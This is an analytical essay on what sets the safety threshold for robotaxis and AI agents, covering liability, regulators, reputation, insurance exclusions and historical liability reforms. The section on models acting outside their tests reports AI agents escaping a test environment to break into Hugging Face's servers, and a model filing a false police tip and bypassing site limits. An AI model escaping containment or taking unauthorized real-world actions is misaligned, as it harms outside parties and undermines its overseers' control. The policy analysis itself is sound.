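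Whether insurance preserves the incentive to be careful depends on what the insurer can see. In Shavell's survey, a company whose premium reflects its actual precautions still takes the right care, because each precaution reduces the premium. But an insurer that can't tell fleets apart might charge each one $60 million, enough for 60 crashes. A fleet with 18 crashes would lose money if it had to buy that policy, and one with 80 would get a bargain. A large taxi company can avoid this problem by insuring itself, but a start-up selling a software agent with no claims history probably can't.

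The risk of a catastrophic verdict can act like a fixed cost. Suppose a flaw in a company's shared software creates a 5 percent chance each year of a $300 million loss, regardless of its ordinary crash rate. The expected loss is $15 million, which leaves $35 million for other crashes and lowers the limit to 35. A cautious board might treat the risk as equivalent to a certain loss of $25 million, which would lower the limit to 25. A fleet a tenth of the size would face the same $15 million expected loss with only $5 million of gains, so it couldn't operate profitably even if it never had an ordinary crash. If the chance of a huge verdict instead rises with every crash, safer driving reduces that risk, and the company should include it in c. Insurance can spread some of the risk, but some states don't allow it to cover punitive damages.

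The company must also recover the cost of developing the agent. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, the maker never develops the driverless car if it must pay more than 29 percent of the harm from crashes. That number is weak evidence about real carmakers, because they chose the cost of safety research so that a cutoff would exist. The model is more informative about timing. Below the cutoff, a maker with more liability eventually builds a safer car, but it starts selling later and sells fewer at first. With few cars on the road, each safety improvement saves it little in payouts, so it spends less on research in the early years. For about the first eight years, its car is less safe than that of a maker with no liability, and the maker with the most liability takes about 20 years to have the safest car.

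## Finding out what sets the bar in practice

A company that counts only its own legal payouts and a company that does a full risk analysis will often make the same choice. Both would ground a self-driving taxi that runs red lights. Their choices differ when a harm is serious but hard to sue over, or when a lawsuit would cost far more than the harm, so those are the cases to look for.

### Telling the pressures apart

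Suppose a payments agent makes two mistakes a year. It sends one customer's $50,000 to a stranger, and it overcharges 50,000 other customers by a dollar each. Hardly anyone sues over a dollar, so a company that cares only about payouts will fix the first problem and leave the second alone. A company using risk analysis might also start with the first, because losing $50,000 can ruin someone, but it would fix the overcharges too if the repair cost less than $50,000.

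Other changes in circumstances should also affect the two kinds of bar differently:

| Change | Liability-based bar | Risk-based bar |
|---|---|---|
| Courts in one state award more than courts in another | Stricter where awards are higher | The same in both |
| Someone else becomes the likely defendant | Looser | No change |
| Victims find it harder to sue | Looser | No change |
| Errors become more frequent or more severe | Stricter only if payouts rise | Stricter |

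If a regulator sets the safety bar, the company expands soon after the regulator loosens a rule and stops when it loses a permit. If concern for its reputation sets the bar, the company reacts to publicity, even over an incident that gives nobody grounds to sue.

These tests can mislead. A company that expects a lawsuit may act before anyone files one. It may also write one version of its software for the whole country, so the toughest state's courts influence its cars everywhere. Only the strictest pressure has a visible effect, so a company that already holds back to protect its brand may not react to a change in damages law, even if it would care a great deal about lawsuits with a less valuable brand.

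### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo says it uses risk analysis to decide when its cars are ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "avoidance of unreasonable risk" as central to the leading methods of automotive safety. Waymo says in the paper that it will take its cars into a new environment only when its test methods support a finding that they are ready, and that after launch it checks whether they perform as the approval assumed. Its engineers published fuller guidelines in 2025, which cover predicted crash risk, among other things.

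Those documents are weaker evidence than they look. Lawyers also use "unreasonable risk" to describe negligence, and a company that expects lawsuits has good reason to document a careful process. And Waymo doesn't publish the crash rate at which it would refuse to release a new version.

Waymo's choice of cities is more informative. The American Tort Reform Association, a business group that wants smaller awards, has repeatedly put California and Georgia on its list of "judicial hellholes". Waymo still launched in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Atlanta before most of the country. These are large markets, so the revenue may have outweighed the legal risk, but fear of juries didn't keep Waymo out. Regulation did restrict it in New York City, where state law required a person at the wheel when Waymo began testing in 2025.

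Waymo has also changed its software over errors that gave nobody an injury claim. In the fall of 2025, federal regulators, who can order recalls, opened an inquiry into Waymo taxis that had driven past stopped school buses. The cars had not hit any children, but Waymo recalled the software in December. It had refused when the Austin school district, which can't order a recall, asked it to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses.

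Waymo has sharply reduced the rear-end crashes in which its own car is behind, which it would usually have to pay for, but has made less progress on those in which another driver runs into its car. This difference could be an effect of liability, but engineering explains it just as well, because Waymo controls only its own car's brakes. It would be more revealing to know whether Waymo has ever paid for a change that prevents only crashes for which other drivers are liable.

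On this evidence, Waymo's own safety analysis probably sets its bar most of the time, and regulators force particular fixes.

### Uber in Arizona

In December 2016, Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without a state testing permit. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Uber moved to escape a regulator, not to reduce the damages it might owe. Arizona's constitution forbids any limit on damages for death or injury, so Uber had no reason to expect small awards there.

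Fifteen months later one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Uber had turned off the automatic braking to avoid erratic driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The company was rich and could have expected to pay heavily for a death, but evidently neither that prospect nor any risk analysis persuaded it to leave the automatic braking on or keep a second person watching the road.

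Uber stopped testing in every city within a day of the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test. The company settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash. When testing resumed in Pittsburgh that December, each car had two operators and working automatic brakes.

The settlement amount is secret, but it is unlikely to have been the main cost. Uber reported spending $457 million in 2018 on research for self-driving and similar projects, so even a $20 million settlement would equal only about 16 days of that spending. Uber stopped before the governor acted, which suggests that it was worried about its reputation or didn't know whether its cars were safe. It sold its self-driving business to a competitor, Aurora, in 2020.

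### Cruise after the San Francisco crash

The injury claim was also a small part of what Cruise lost. One of its taxis hit and dragged a pedestrian on October 2, 2023, and California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on October 24. According to Fortune (2024), the department cited an "unreasonable risk to public safety". Fortune later reported that regulators also alleged Cruise had withheld important details of the crash.

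Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide. California's order had no legal force in Arizona or Texas, so it can't fully explain that decision. Cruise needed to regain the trust of officials and passengers everywhere, and a bad crash in Phoenix would have made that much harder.

The formal penalties were small. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, according to ABC News' *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (2024). E&E News' *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* reports that the company paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case. In its agreement with the US Department of Justice, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators. These penalties and the upper end of the reported $8 million to $12 million settlement total $14 million.

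General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. It expected this to save more than $1 billion a year, enough to cover the whole $14 million in about five days.

GM said it was closing the business because of the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. That is plausible, although the crash and the loss of the permits had also put Cruise a year further behind Waymo. Earlier, GM had blamed poor leadership for the crisis. A law firm that Cruise paid to investigate found that executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators, according to Fortune. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's. Nobody outside GM therefore knows how much the prospect of future lawsuits affected its decision,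 though the claim from this crash can't have mattered much.

### Mercedes takes responsibility and Tesla leaves it with the driver

Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes caused by Drive Pilot, a system that drives in slow highway traffic and lets the person at the wheel look away. It also tightly restricted the system's use. In Germany, the top speed was at first 60 km/h (37 mph). In the United States, it was 40 mph, and the system could be used only on approved freeways in California and Nevada, by day and in heavy traffic.

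A company that has agreed to pay for crashes might well choose such limits, but a risk analysis would also call for them because nobody is watching the road. International rules originally capped systems of this kind at 60 km/h, then raised the cap to 130 km/h in January 2023. Mercedes didn't go above 60 until 2025, when it raised its limit to 95. The cap doesn't explain those two years of delay, although each faster version still needed approval. Engineering is a likely reason, since a car needs nearly five times the braking distance at 130 km/h that it needs at 60.

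The original limits were also almost identical in Germany and the United States, even though American juries can award far more for pain and suffering and can add punitive damages. This is only weak evidence against liability as the deciding factor, because Mercedes designed the system for Germany first. The promise also changed less in Germany than it seemed to, because German law already makes a car's registered keeper strictly liable and requires liability insurance. Mercedes reportedly left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in early 2026 because it was expensive and few customers wanted it.

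Tesla's customers have to supervise its driver-assistance software and share the blame for crashes, but its robotaxis have no customer at the wheel. If liability matters to Tesla, it should be more cautious with the robotaxis, and it was. Reuters' *Autopilot verdict deals Tesla a 'black eye', threatens Musk's robotaxi ambitions* reports that the 2025 launch in Austin used about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. Tesla's customers were already using similar software nationwide.

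Risk analysis could justify the same difference, since a taxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody ready to take the wheel. Regulation could too, since a car with a responsible driver doesn't need a permit for driverless operation. Tesla therefore avoids both a regulator and a good deal of liability by keeping the driver in charge.

Tesla's handling of the name "Autopilot" makes it easier to tell the two pressures apart. Tesla kept the name after losing the Benavides case in August 2025, even though its marketing had been part of the case against it. That December, California's DMV found the name misleading and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's license to sell cars in the state. By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing there. Mike Nelson, a lawyer, told Reuters just after the verdict that he expected it to increase public pressure on regulators. It may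 have done so, but the DMV had brought its case three years before the verdict.

### Models that acted outside their tests

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee AI safety was to make creators liable for what they build, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Several incidents that summer partly test this view, because AI developers changed their practices before any court had ruled.

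The most serious incident involved OpenAI models that escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing material.

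| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| July 30 | Anthropic, a rival developer, discloses three incidents involving its own models |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and added safeguards |
| August 31 | Anthropic describes pauses in its testing and new rules for outside testers |
| September | California announces an investigation of OpenAI |
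| October 9 | Anthropic reports more unintended actions, including a false police tip |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI may have expected a lawsuit long before November, so the order of events doesn't rule out liability as a motive, but the sums involved make it less likely to be the main one. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each proven violation, and it alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents. If a court counted each incident once, the penalty would be about $400,000. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes expert estimates that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of its training.

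The lawsuit could still become expensive, because a court could count violations differently and California is also asking OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices in question. The state also wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such an order could restrict OpenAI far more than a fine.

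OpenAI attributes the safeguards to risk, and told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its written policy required a pause at that level. When a company writes a rule in advance and then follows it at considerable sacrifice, that is good evidence of risk analysis.

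Yet OpenAI had missed warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its procedures were too weak to stop the problem while it was private, and it tightened them once an outside company had been publicly hacked. Publicity and embarrassment probably mattered, regardless of the policy. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting the pause as planned. California alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. If this is true, it is unclear whether OpenAI responded as firmly to the others.

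Anthropic's response is harder to attribute to liability, at least at first, because a break-in by OpenAI's models gave nobody a claim against Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation that found Anthropic's own incidents. The company then paused its cybersecurity tests and some training while it added monitoring. It had already moved engineers to security work that spring. OpenAI's accident had given Anthropic information about its own risks, and a safety bar based on risk should change in response to such information.

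The false police tip is the clearest case of a company reacting to an error that did almost no harm. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Anthropic still changed its training, and Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

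The government may have had more influence than the courts. Some of the incidents involved government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every affected agency. On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's AI task force warned developers that it would not tolerate slow notification or inadequate fixes. The legal threat was much vaguer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, said agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

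These incidents happened during tests and internal use, so they provide little evidence of how many errors a developer accepts in a product it sells. OpenAI kept working on its customer products throughout the pause. At least eight states were already suing it over ChatGPT's conversations with users, and liability may matter more for those products.

### What insurers will cover

The cover that insurers refuse is a clue to how they see the legal risk, because their business depends on predicting claims. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI and so covered its errors by default, which *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation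 that arise from generative AI.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code. This definition covers almost any software agent built on a language model.

Lyons explains that insurers fear one error repeated many times. A badly calibrated AI inspection system can pass a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a payments agent built on the same model, and a flaw costs each of them $400,000 in one week. An insurer covering all of them owes $400 million at once, even if the agent had a lower error rate than clerks over the previous five years. The exclusions therefore reflect the danger of simultaneous losses and a shortage of claims data, and are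 not evidence that agents make more mistakes than people.

The exclusions also matter less for a payments agent than the headlines suggest. A general liability policy doesn't normally cover purely financial losses, so a firm whose agent pays a fraudster would claim on its professional or cyber insurance. The exclusions matter more to a business whose chatbot defames somebody or gives advice that leads to a physical injury.

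It isn't clear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who, by July, had seen more and more insurers file to use them. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers exclude AI more often than they expressly cover it. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies still didn't mention AI in September. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle has reason to object, since brokers earn money by arranging cover.

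If liability set the bar for ordinary businesses, those that lost their insurance cover should have cut back on agents or demanded safer ones. But many haven't noticed the loss, according to Erin Kenneally in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Her company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, which gives her a reason to stress the problem. If she is right, these businesses can't be adjusting their use of agents to a risk they don't know they carry.

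Some companies now sell cover for AI errors, and their conditions can set their own safety bar. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and bear the remaining risk itself. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million. That money alone would cover only 25 losses of $400,000, so Harbor will need larger insurers behind it. Another start-up, AIUC, audits agents against its own safety standard before it insures them.

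How much insurance improves safety depends on the terms of the cover. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced cover in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than initially expected. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent might trigger a payment, but one that had always been 85 percent accurate would not, even though it misled just as many customers. Such cover gives the insurer a reason to watch for deterioration, but someone else has to decide whether the starting error rate was low enough.

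### Contracts and people who take the blame

A company can also lower its legal costs without making its agent safer. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) reports that many sellers of AI legal help include broad liability waivers in their terms of service and describe their product as "legal information" or "self-help". Its examples include DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". Even when a waiver doesn't block a claim, customers still have to prove that bad advice caused their loss, and people usually turn to these services because they can't afford a lawyer.

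Suppose each serious error costs a customer $10,000 and, without a waiver, would cost the company $2,000 on average. A $1,000 check that prevents one error is worth buying. If a waiver defeats nine claims in ten, the average payout falls to $200, and a company that looks only at payouts will skip the check. The customer's loss hasn't changed, so a risk-based bar would still require the check. A company that dropped such a check soon after adding a waiver would reveal that it sets its bar by payouts rather than risk.

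A waiver doesn't bind a regulator. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that it was without evidence. A waiver also doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. Pedestrians haven't accepted a taxi company's terms, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to let OpenAI's models into its servers. If liability set a company's safety bar, the company would therefore take more care with outsiders than with its own customers.

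Another way to shift blame is to keep a person in the process. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The safety driver in Tempe is the usual example. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. This doesn't prove that Uber put her there to take the blame. Because she worked for Uber, her presence did little to protect the company from a civil claim.

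A firm can measure whether a human reviewer is a real precaution by slipping fake errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. Take the firm that pays $5 for a person to check a large payment, which buys ten minutes at $30 an hour. If the firm allows only 30 seconds, the check costs 25 cents. Suppose it then tests the reviewer with a hundred fake errors. If she stops 90, the review works. If she stops only ten, and the firm keeps the arrangement without giving her more time, it is keeping the review for some reason other than catching errors.

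A company may pay for human oversight because of regulation rather than fear of blame. Amir and colleagues note that some jurisdictions restrict legal advice given without a licensed lawyer's oversight. A company offering legal advice there has to pay for a lawyer even if the lawyer catches few errors and the company never considers liability.

### When companies say liability is holding them back

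There is little public evidence that companies have held back an agent because of lawsuits. Annual reports don't help much. Tesla warns investors about product liability claims in its reports, but companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out. The warning therefore doesn't show that Tesla delayed a product or made it safer.

In 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Fear of lawsuits could be part of that last reason, but Gartner did not list it separately.

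Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that strict liability would impede the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper also proposes a system for managing that exposure, and it doesn't base the prediction on evidence of companies holding back. Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and advises companies to document their controls, which they could do without preventing any errors.

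Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their legal risk. A company that wants Congress to limit its liability benefits from saying that lawsuits are keeping a useful product off the market, while one that sells agents to banks would rather say that the risk is under control. Either statement is more believable if the company can name the product it held back, the legal claims it expected and a place with lower damages where it released the product.

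A regulator could get better evidence by asking a company which precautions it considered and rejected, what each would have cost, how much harm it would have prevented and how much it would have saved the company in payouts. Suppose the company rejected a cheap fix that would have prevented large losses spread over thousands of customers, and in the same year spent more than the harm was worth to prevent one injury that would have been expensive in court. A company that weighed the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent would not make both decisions, but one that weighed it against expected legal costs would.

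## Judging whether the bar is too high or too low

A company that sets its safety bar by legal costs can end up close to the risk-based bar if those costs roughly match the harm it causes. How well they match depends on the kind of harm, so a single verdict on all AI agents would be wrong for many of them. Agents are too new to have a long record of lawsuits. But in three older American industries, companies pulled out after a wave of lawsuits, and Congress then reduced their liability. Economists have measured some of the results.

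### Light aircraft

Until 1994, people hurt in a small-plane crash could sue the manufacturer over a plane of almost any age. Lawsuits reached about 900 a year in the early 1980s. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna left the market and Piper went bankrupt. Congress then passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most suits against the manufacturer once a plane is 18 years old. By 2001 there were about 80 suits a year, and both companies were making small planes again, Piper under new owners.

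Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cutoff to study how the right to sue affects the people who fly. The manufacturers had designed these planes decades earlier and could do little about them, so a sudden change in accidents had to come from owners and pilots. When owners lost the right to sue, accidents fell 11 percent, from about 74 to about 66 a year per 10,000 planes. Planes that turned 18 in later years had almost the same drop. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no drop. Their later, published estimate was a 13.6 percent drop, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

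They favor moral hazard as the explanation, meaning people take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Without a manufacturer to sue, owners retired planes sooner and cut night flying by about two thirds. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

Some of this improvement came from owners giving up flights they would have enjoyed. The 11 percent refers to the chance that a plane has an accident in a given year, so a plane that stays in its hangar counts as a safety gain. Accidents relative to the amount of flying showed no obvious change. The result also can't show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes, because every plane in the comparison already existed. The reform took away the right to sue from passengers in old planes as well as from the owners, and Congress gave those passengers no other source of compensation.

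Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that manufacturers' liability expenses rose 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90 percent fall in sales to those expenses and estimate that the resulting older fleet had an accident rate 25 to 35 percent higher. Some pilots switched to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Lawsuits probably don't explain the whole fall in sales, because manufacturers shipped only about 2,800 planes in 2000, six years after the reform, although people could still sue over those new planes for 18 years.

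Moral hazard is a minor problem for robotaxis, because a passenger has no controls and few pedestrians would step in front of a car just because its owner can pay. The user of a software agent is more like the pilot, because she decides whether it may spend money or delete files, and whether to read its plan before approving it. If the developer refunded every loss, the user would have less reason to check. Splitting the loss doesn't solve the problem. If an error costs $100,000 and the developer pays 60 percent, the developer acts as though it cost $60,000 and the user as though it cost $40,000, so both take too little care.

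A time limit on liability like the one for planes would work badly for software. Cessna couldn't redesign a plane it had sold in 1975, but a developer can update an old agent or switch it off, and liability gives the developer a reason to do so.

### Childhood vaccines

Parents filed nine suits against makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. Manning (1996) estimates that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million fewer children properly immunized against these diseases and polio.

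Lawsuits weren't the only reason manufacturers left. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, found that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality also drive vaccine makers out, often until only one or a few remain. Lederle's figure was its own forecast of what it might owe, not the amount it had paid.

In 1986 Congress replaced most of these lawsuits with a compensation program. An injured person files a petition against the federal government and doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective. If the injury is on an official list and appears within the listed time after vaccination, the person doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it either. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. In return, manufacturers no longer face claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

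This exchange can leave a family with no compensation from either the program or the manufacturer. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a vaccine dose in 1992 and still had a seizure disorder as a teenager. The program rejected her parents' claim, although it paid $126,800 toward their legal fees and costs. They then sued the manufacturer over the vaccine's design, but the Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 law barred the claim.

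The program has paid many other petitioners. By August 2026 it had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360, paying out about $5.6 billion, according to HRSA (2026), the federal agency that runs it. The dismissals include thousands of petitions that blamed vaccines for autism. HRSA says the program compensates about one person per million doses, but its figures for 2006 to 2024 work out to about two. Awards averaged roughly $836,000 in the decade to 2010, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, which supported the manufacturer in the Bruesewitz case.

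The reform increased vaccine supply more than it increased research. In *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*, Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023) compared vaccines that the 1986 law protected with unprotected ones between 1980 and 1995. Production of the protected vaccines rose, but the number of clinical trials did not. When Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid for more vaccines, production rose three to six times as much as it had under the 1986 law, and companies also ran more trials. The comparison included only four protected vaccines, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The study also didn't measure whether the vaccines became more or less safe once the lawsuits stopped.

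Robotaxis, like vaccines, protect people who never pay for them. A safer taxi is less likely to hit a pedestrian, just as a vaccinated child is less likely to infect a neighbor. But the legal exposure of robotaxis is much smaller relative to revenue. Even if it had to pay twice the cost of the harm it causes, a taxi company with Waymo's crash rate would owe about $3.35 on a five-mile ride. That is about a sixth of a $20 fare, compared with 200 times revenue in the vaccine case.

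The vaccine program also depends on knowing which injuries vaccines can cause and how soon they appear. Somebody could write a similar list for car crashes, but it would be much harder to write one for the errors of a software agent that does many different jobs.

### Materials for medical implants

In the 1980s a company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States, using about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer in each. The joints began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that DuPont won every case that went to trial, but that the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from selling the material for the joints.

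In a January 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont told its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. It stopped supplying companies that made permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already done the same after lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

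Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had caused the trouble, and studied implants such as heart valves and pacemakers. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy from other suppliers more easily. That difference makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients wanted fewer implants.

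In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they don't subtract the harm that some of those devices would have done. Under the exemption, a patient whose implant maker has gone bankrupt may also have nobody left to sue, and Congress set up no fund for these patients.

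This is an extreme case. In a later study of leading device companies, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits reduced new product launches in the device category involved but not in other categories. The companies didn't patent less.

A large AI developer could find itself in DuPont's position. It sells access to one model, and thousands of small companies build agents on it. If one of those companies fails and its customers sue the developer, the developer may decide that such clients aren't worth having. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, because the harm is hard to predict and many of the innovators are small enough to go bankrupt.

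The parallel is weaker than it looks because a developer can earn far more from an agent than DuPont earned from a jaw joint, and has far more control over the result. The developer's model makes the decisions, whereas DuPont had no part in designing the joint. A developer would probably respond to lawsuits by forbidding a few risky uses, such as choosing drug doses, and keep selling the agent for other uses. Whether that would help or harm patients depends on how well doctors choose doses without the agent.

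### Why the bar for robotaxis may be too high

Several features of robotaxi crashes push a company's legal costs up toward the harm it causes, and sometimes past it. The victims have visible injuries, the car has recorded the crash, and the company can pay. Many of the people who benefit from safer driving also never buy a ride. In the earlier fleet calculation, a company that paid twice the harm it caused would have kept a fleet off the road even if the fleet injured 40 percent fewer people than human drivers.

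People who favor high exposure to liability argue that it improves safety, and some evidence supports them. Galasso and Luo review two large studies in which more liability went with more innovation on average. In one, large American companies that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also did more research, though that may only be because risky industries need plenty of both. In the other, which is more convincing, patenting of medical devices fell after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

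High payments may also help the public accept driverless cars. Pedestrians have less to complain about if the company pays in full for any injury. If Congress capped the payments and a badly hurt child received only a fraction of her medical costs, a city might well try to ban the cars.

The companies have also kept deploying. Waymo reportedly plans a much larger fleet, and Tesla kept its robotaxi service running after the Benavides verdict. Light-aircraft makers closed and blamed lawsuits, but no robotaxi company is known to have done so. Cruise closed after losing its permits and a lot of money.

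These are good reasons to doubt that liability is holding Waymo back, but they apply less to other companies. Waymo has an excellent safety record and Alphabet's money behind it, so lawsuits should be less likely to stop it than any other company. A smaller company whose cars were 30 percent safer than human drivers might never apply for a permit because of the likely payouts, and nobody would hear about it. Passengers would then have fewer companies to choose from and probably higher fares, so more of them would keep driving themselves.

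The most likely error for robotaxis is therefore a starting threshold that is somewhat too strict for new companies. That may change once most cars are driverless, because many crashes will then be between two of them, and Shavell's model suggests that ordinary manufacturer liability would do little to reduce the risk.

### Harm larger than the company's assets

A company can't lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to worry about the part of a large judgment that it couldn't pay. Steven Shavell called this "the judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper of that name. Amir and colleagues think the problem is acute for AI legal advice, because a start-up with little money can advise thousands of people.

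Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells a bookkeeping agent to 5,000 small firms. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that a flaw in the agent will cause errors in every firm's tax return, costing each firm $10,000. The total loss would be $50 million, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. But the start-up can pay only $2 million, so its expected payout is $40,000 a year, or four cents per dollar of harm.

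A testing program that costs $300,000 a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year but reduce the start-up's expected payouts by only $20,000, so a company that looked only at payouts would skip it. The owners may have more to lose than the company's current assets. If investors valued the start-up at $20 million and the disaster would wipe that out, testing would save them an expected $200,000 a year, which is still less than the program costs.

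The same start-up has a good incentive to avoid small errors, because it can pay the $10,000 if the agent spoils one firm's return. A record of prompt refunds for small mistakes is therefore no evidence that a company is guarding against a large one.

The legal rule also affects which precautions the start-up would buy. Suppose a simpler check costs $30,000 a year and would also halve the risk. Under strict liability, the start-up would still have to pay for the remaining failures, so the check would save it only $20,000 and wouldn't be worth buying. Under negligence, if courts regarded the check as reasonable care, running it would remove all of the start-up's liability. The check would then save the full $40,000 and be worth buying. Negligence therefore does better for precautions in this cost range, but it still wouldn't lead the start-up to buy the $300,000 program.

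Even the largest AI developers are judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. If a model helped someone start an epidemic that did $10 trillion of harm, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most ten cents on the dollar. It would probably pay much less, because its value would collapse when investors learned the cause. If the harm were ten times greater, the developer could lose no more. Its staff would also have a strong reason to be careful that is unrelated to lawsuits, because they would face the same epidemic as everyone else.

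### Losses that never become claims

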